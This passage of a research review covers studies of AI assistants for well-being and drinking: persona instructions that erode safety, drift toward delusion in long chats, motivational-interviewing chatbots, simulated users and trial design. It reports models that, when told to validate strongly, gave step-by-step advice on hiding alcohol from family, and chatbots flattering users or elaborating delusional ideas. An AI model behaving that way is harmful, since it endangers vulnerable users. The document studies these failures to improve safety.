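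In *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, Lalwani and Salam (2026) measured how much a model's instructions affect its replies. They wrote 80 messages with a model's help, each from an imaginary person who wanted support for something harmful. Six models answered each message three times, once with no instructions, once with an instruction to be supportive and friendly, and once with an instruction to validate the user's feelings strongly. GPT-4o then scored the 1,440 replies from 0 to 2 on several measures.

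The mild instruction raised empathy from 1.69 to 1.85 and did not significantly affect safety. The strong validation instruction raised empathy no further (1.84), but it lowered the score for not endorsing harm from 1.44 to 1.06 and the score for suggesting outside help from 1.26 to 0.75. Under that instruction, several models gave step-by-step advice to someone who drank alone in a garage and wanted to hide the bottles from their family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2 stayed about as safe under all three instructions, while the Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models became clearly less safe. Designers therefore can't assume that a warm persona that is safe on one model will be safe on another.

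### Giving the model a running score

The danger of growing delusional conviction builds up over many replies, so testing single replies misses it. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) simulated long conversations in *AI Psychosis*. To create each simulated user, they gave a small model five Reddit posts by a real person and told it to write in that person's style. Some of these people posted often in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices, while others posted only in forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. Each simulated user exchanged 34 turns with GPT-5, Llama-8B or Qwen-8B, and a classifier rated every message from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language.

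The first group's score rose by about 0.02 a turn with all three models, and the second group's fell slightly. The researchers then reran the first group's conversations, telling the assistant the user's current score before each reply. This time the score fell by nearly 0.02 a turn. The assistant stopped elaborating on the user's ideas and began asking neutral questions.

This change needs no retraining, but the evidence for it is indirect. The simulated users were language models, which may follow the assistant's lead more readily than a person with a fixed belief would. The classifier learned from whole forums, including ones on daydreaming and on feeling detached from reality, so it may partly detect the topic. An assistant could then lower the score by changing the subject, without weakening the user's belief. The intervention results also cover only the group that needed help, so it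 is unclear whether a score would make the assistant stiff with other users.

A false alarm does little harm here, but the score is still an inference about someone's mental health. Shimgekar and colleagues say that using it requires proper consent. A developer can limit the intrusion by deleting the score when the conversation ends.

The counselling studies with real smokers and drinkers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old. The most recent models in the tests without human participants are GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1, all from 2025. Newer models may drift less or resist a validating persona better, but a developer has to check this on the model it plans to release.

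### Does the conversation change behaviour?

The most quoted result from the smoking chatbot is that people became more confident that they could quit. Ali and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence, their readiness to quit and the importance of quitting from 0 to 10, before the conversation and again a week later. Confidence rose from 2.8 to 4.5, and importance rose by 0.5. Readiness rose by 0.3, which could be chance (p = 0.22).

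The study had no comparison group, and the researchers had picked mainly people with low confidence from a pool of 159. Regression to the mean would raise such people's ratings even if the intervention had no effect. About 14% of the smokers were less confident after a week. Ali and colleagues chose confidence as their main measure because it predicts quitting, but raising a measure that predicts an outcome doesn't necessarily change the outcome. In EASY, the trial of a one-minute message in Japanese clinics, readiness rose but drinking did not fall.

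Other studies also provide little evidence of changed behaviour. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (Bak, Quan and colleagues, 2025) found that people who talked to a diet chatbot had stronger intentions to change what they ate, but their knowledge and perceptions stayed the same. *New Doc on the Block* (Karve, Calpey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies of automated MI published up to February 2025. Thirteen reported that the system was feasible or that users liked it, and only three reported a substantial change in behaviour. Three of the 15 were randomised trials, all with smokers, and the review lists their outcomes as measures such as motivation and intention to quit.

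A field study in *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood et al., 2026) shows how far attitudes and behaviour can diverge. The study's browser extension sent each reply from ChatGPT or Claude to another company's model, which flagged problems such as overconfidence, invented facts and flattery. Forty-five people who used chatbots for at least an hour a day installed it for two weeks. The extension flagged about 43% of replies in the first week, when it hid the flags from users, and 44% in the second, when it showed them.

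Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their messages changed much less. They asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of flagged replies when the flags were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible (p = 0.32). Challenges and corrections became more common and requests for sources less so. Participants also reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often in the second week than before.

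These flags were mostly about the chatbot's mistakes, so the study is only partly relevant to a remark about wine. It also had no control group, and 45 people are too few to rule out a modest change. But part of the participants' pay depended on rating the flags, so they probably gave them more attention than ordinary users would. A developer that relied on the survey would have judged the tool a success.

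Some participants said they felt more comfortable trusting replies without a flag. The same could happen with drinking. If users know that an assistant sometimes comments on risky habits, they may take its silence to mean that half a bottle a night is fine. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could ask participants about it in a trial.

Randomised trials can track behaviour. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes one in which participants logged their meals daily for seven weeks while using a nutrition chatbot. One group got template messages, another got the same messages reworded by a language model, and the third also got counselling from a model. A food diary is much closer to behaviour than a rating of confidence, although it is still self-reported. The trial had only 26 to 28 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.76 standard deviations or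 more, which is six times the average effect of a brief intervention on drinking.

### Testing before any user sees it

A developer can find many faults without a trial. The MITI suits the conversation after a user accepts an offer to talk. Coders should score the beginning and end of long conversations separately, because one average would hide the kind of drift the Flinders team saw.

The scale doesn't suit a four-sentence opening, which has too few reflections and questions to count. A better test is a checklist of whether the reply answers the request first, whether the fact about alcohol is true and relevant, whether the assistant avoids suggesting a diagnosis, and whether it drops the subject if the user objects. The test set also needs plenty of conversations in which the assistant shouldn't bring up the user's drinking, such as a request for a recipe with red wine or help with a novel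 about a drinker. Otherwise a model that comments on every mention of alcohol will get a high score.

Coding by hand is slow and expensive. *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction* (Han, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes work on automating it from audio recordings. For text, a developer can have a model, preferably from another company, do most of the coding and have people code a sample to check it. People won't always agree with each other either. When Elangovan and colleagues compared labels on 100 conversations, a second person agreed with the reference label about whether there was any problem in 71% of them, and the model agreed with it in 75%.

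Simulated users let a developer test thousands of conversations without exposing anyone to a bad one, but they tend to be too agreeable. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.2 play 83 smokers based on the people who had talked to Ali and colleagues' chatbot. GPT-5.2 also played three counsellors, one deliberately pushy and confrontational. With ordinary simulated smokers, the confrontational counsellor got a commitment to change in 89% of conversations, compared with 94% under the chatbot's original instructions, so the test barely distinguished good counselling from bad.

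Zhu and colleagues then built stricter simulated smokers who reveal their reasons for change only gradually and refuse to open up when the counsellor confronts them. The confrontational counsellor's success rate fell to 0%, and the original chatbot's fell to 23%. A third counsellor, designed for this part of MI, reached 99%.

The stricter simulation is a better test of technique, but it can't show that the technique works on people. The confrontational counsellor failed because the researchers had written MI theory into the smokers' rules. The third counsellor could also see the simulation's signals about how the conversation was going, which no real counsellor can. And 47% of the simulated smokers' turns contained invented facts, compared with 7% for real smokers by the same measure. Simulated users are therefore useful for finding harmful replies and comparing versions of a model, but not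 for estimating how much less people will drink.

### A trial with a fair comparison

Only a randomised trial can show whether this kind of reply helps. The trial should compare the new reply with the assistant's ordinary answer, which will sometimes already mention that wine disturbs sleep. The developer shouldn't remove this mention to make the comparison cleaner, because the control group would then get a misleading answer. The developer should record how often ordinary answers include it, since the trial measures only what the new reply adds.

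The software should randomise people when they mention a qualifying amount of alcohol. Suppose one user in a hundred ever does so, and the assistant's remark lowers those people's drinking by 0.12 standard deviations. If the developer randomised all its users, the average effect would shrink to about 0.0012 standard deviations, and the trial would need nearly 11 million people in each group. Randomising people only when they mention such an amount avoids this and also makes the two groups comparable, since everyone in both has just mentioned drinking that much.

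The main outcome should be weekly drinking after six and twelve months, because effects often fade within a year. A separate research team should ask the questions, so that participants don't have to report to the assistant that commented on their drinking. The team should ask only a few questions about alcohol and mix them with others about health, as EASY did. The assistant will probably change during the year, but updates will affect both groups equally if they are studied at the same time.

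To check what people report, the team should also ask some participants for a finger-prick blood sample. Laboratories can test it for phosphatidylethanol, which forms in the blood when people drink alcohol and stays detectable for several weeks. For gambling, account records of deposits are better than memory. For compulsive use of the assistant, the developer has its own logs, but it also needs to ask participants about their use of other assistants, since a user may have switched.

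Researchers must define harms before the trial and count them in both groups. A good start for judging the replies is Wang and colleagues' list of failures, which includes normalising a risky habit, minimising a danger and failing to mention professional help. The follow-up survey should also cover effects that transcripts can't show, such as shame, hiding the drinking and switching to another assistant. Researchers should report how many people in each group drank substantially more than before.

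### How many people it takes

For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

n = 15.7 / SMD²

The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), and the 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages. The last column gives each effect in grams of alcohol a week, using the standard deviations of 120 g and 216 g a week from the two Swedish trials.

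| Effect to detect (SMD) | Where the figure comes from | People per group | Difference in weekly drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | The effect EASY aimed to detect | About 250 | 30 to 54 g |
| 0.12 | The pooled effect of brief conversations on drinking | About 1,090 | 14 to 26 g |
| 0.05 | A guess for a single remark | About 6,280 | 6 to 11 g |

Because the formula squares the effect, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. A remark that only half of users read therefore needs a trial four times as large. The figures count only people who answer the final survey. If 60% do, a trial designed to detect an effect of 0.05 must start with about 10,500 people in each group. The total, about 21,000, exceeds the number of people in all the trials behind the main Cochrane estimate combined.

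No clinic could recruit that many people, but the developer of a widely used assistant could. If 1% of invited users agreed to take part and one in twenty of those mentioned a qualifying amount of alcohol during the trial, the developer would have to invite about 42 million people, less than 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The software delivers the remark the same way every time and at almost no cost, so the main expense is the follow-up.

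A trial of this size could also detect fairly rare harms. If 1% of the control group felt ashamed of their drinking after the conversation and 1.6% of the other group did, a trial with 6,280 people in each group would have more than an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 250 in each, the researchers would expect two or three cases in the control group and four in the other, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

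A larger trial does not remove bias, however. If people who got the remark understate their drinking by 8 g a week out of politeness, a small trial will probably miss the difference, but in a huge one it will appear as a significant benefit. The blood samples therefore matter more as the trial grows. Large companies can also test many wordings at once. If 20 wordings all do nothing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will differ significantly from the ordinary answer. The researchers should therefore register one main comparison in advance and publish the result whatever it is.

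### What users have to agree to

The trial needs review by an independent ethics committee and explicit consent that is separate from the terms of service, because it selects people by what they reveal about their health and follows them for a year. Running it without asking anyone, as companies routinely do when they compare two versions of a product, isn't acceptable. Users should know that researchers will analyse their conversations, who will see the data and how to withdraw.

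A consent form about alcohol would recruit people who are willing to discuss their drinking, and the trial would no longer test an unrequested remark. A reasonable compromise is to ask people in advance to consent to a study of how an assistant answers questions about health and daily life. The researchers should state on the form that software will check conversations for mentions of habits such as alcohol use, that some answers will differ from the usual ones, and that surveys will follow. They don't have to reveal which remark they are testing, as long as the ethics committee agrees and they explain it to participants afterwards. They also need separate consent for the blood test.

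Even a good consent process narrows the sample. In the Safety Nudges study, 45 of 134 eligible people completed both weeks, although they could earn about $100. Researchers should compare people who join with people who decline, as far as they can without using the conversations of those who declined.

Users in both groups should get urgent safety information, such as a warning about stopping suddenly for someone who shakes in the mornings, or an emergency number for anyone who needs one. The first trials should include only adults. Because the developer has an interest in the product's success, an independent committee should review the harm counts during the trial and have the power to stop it.
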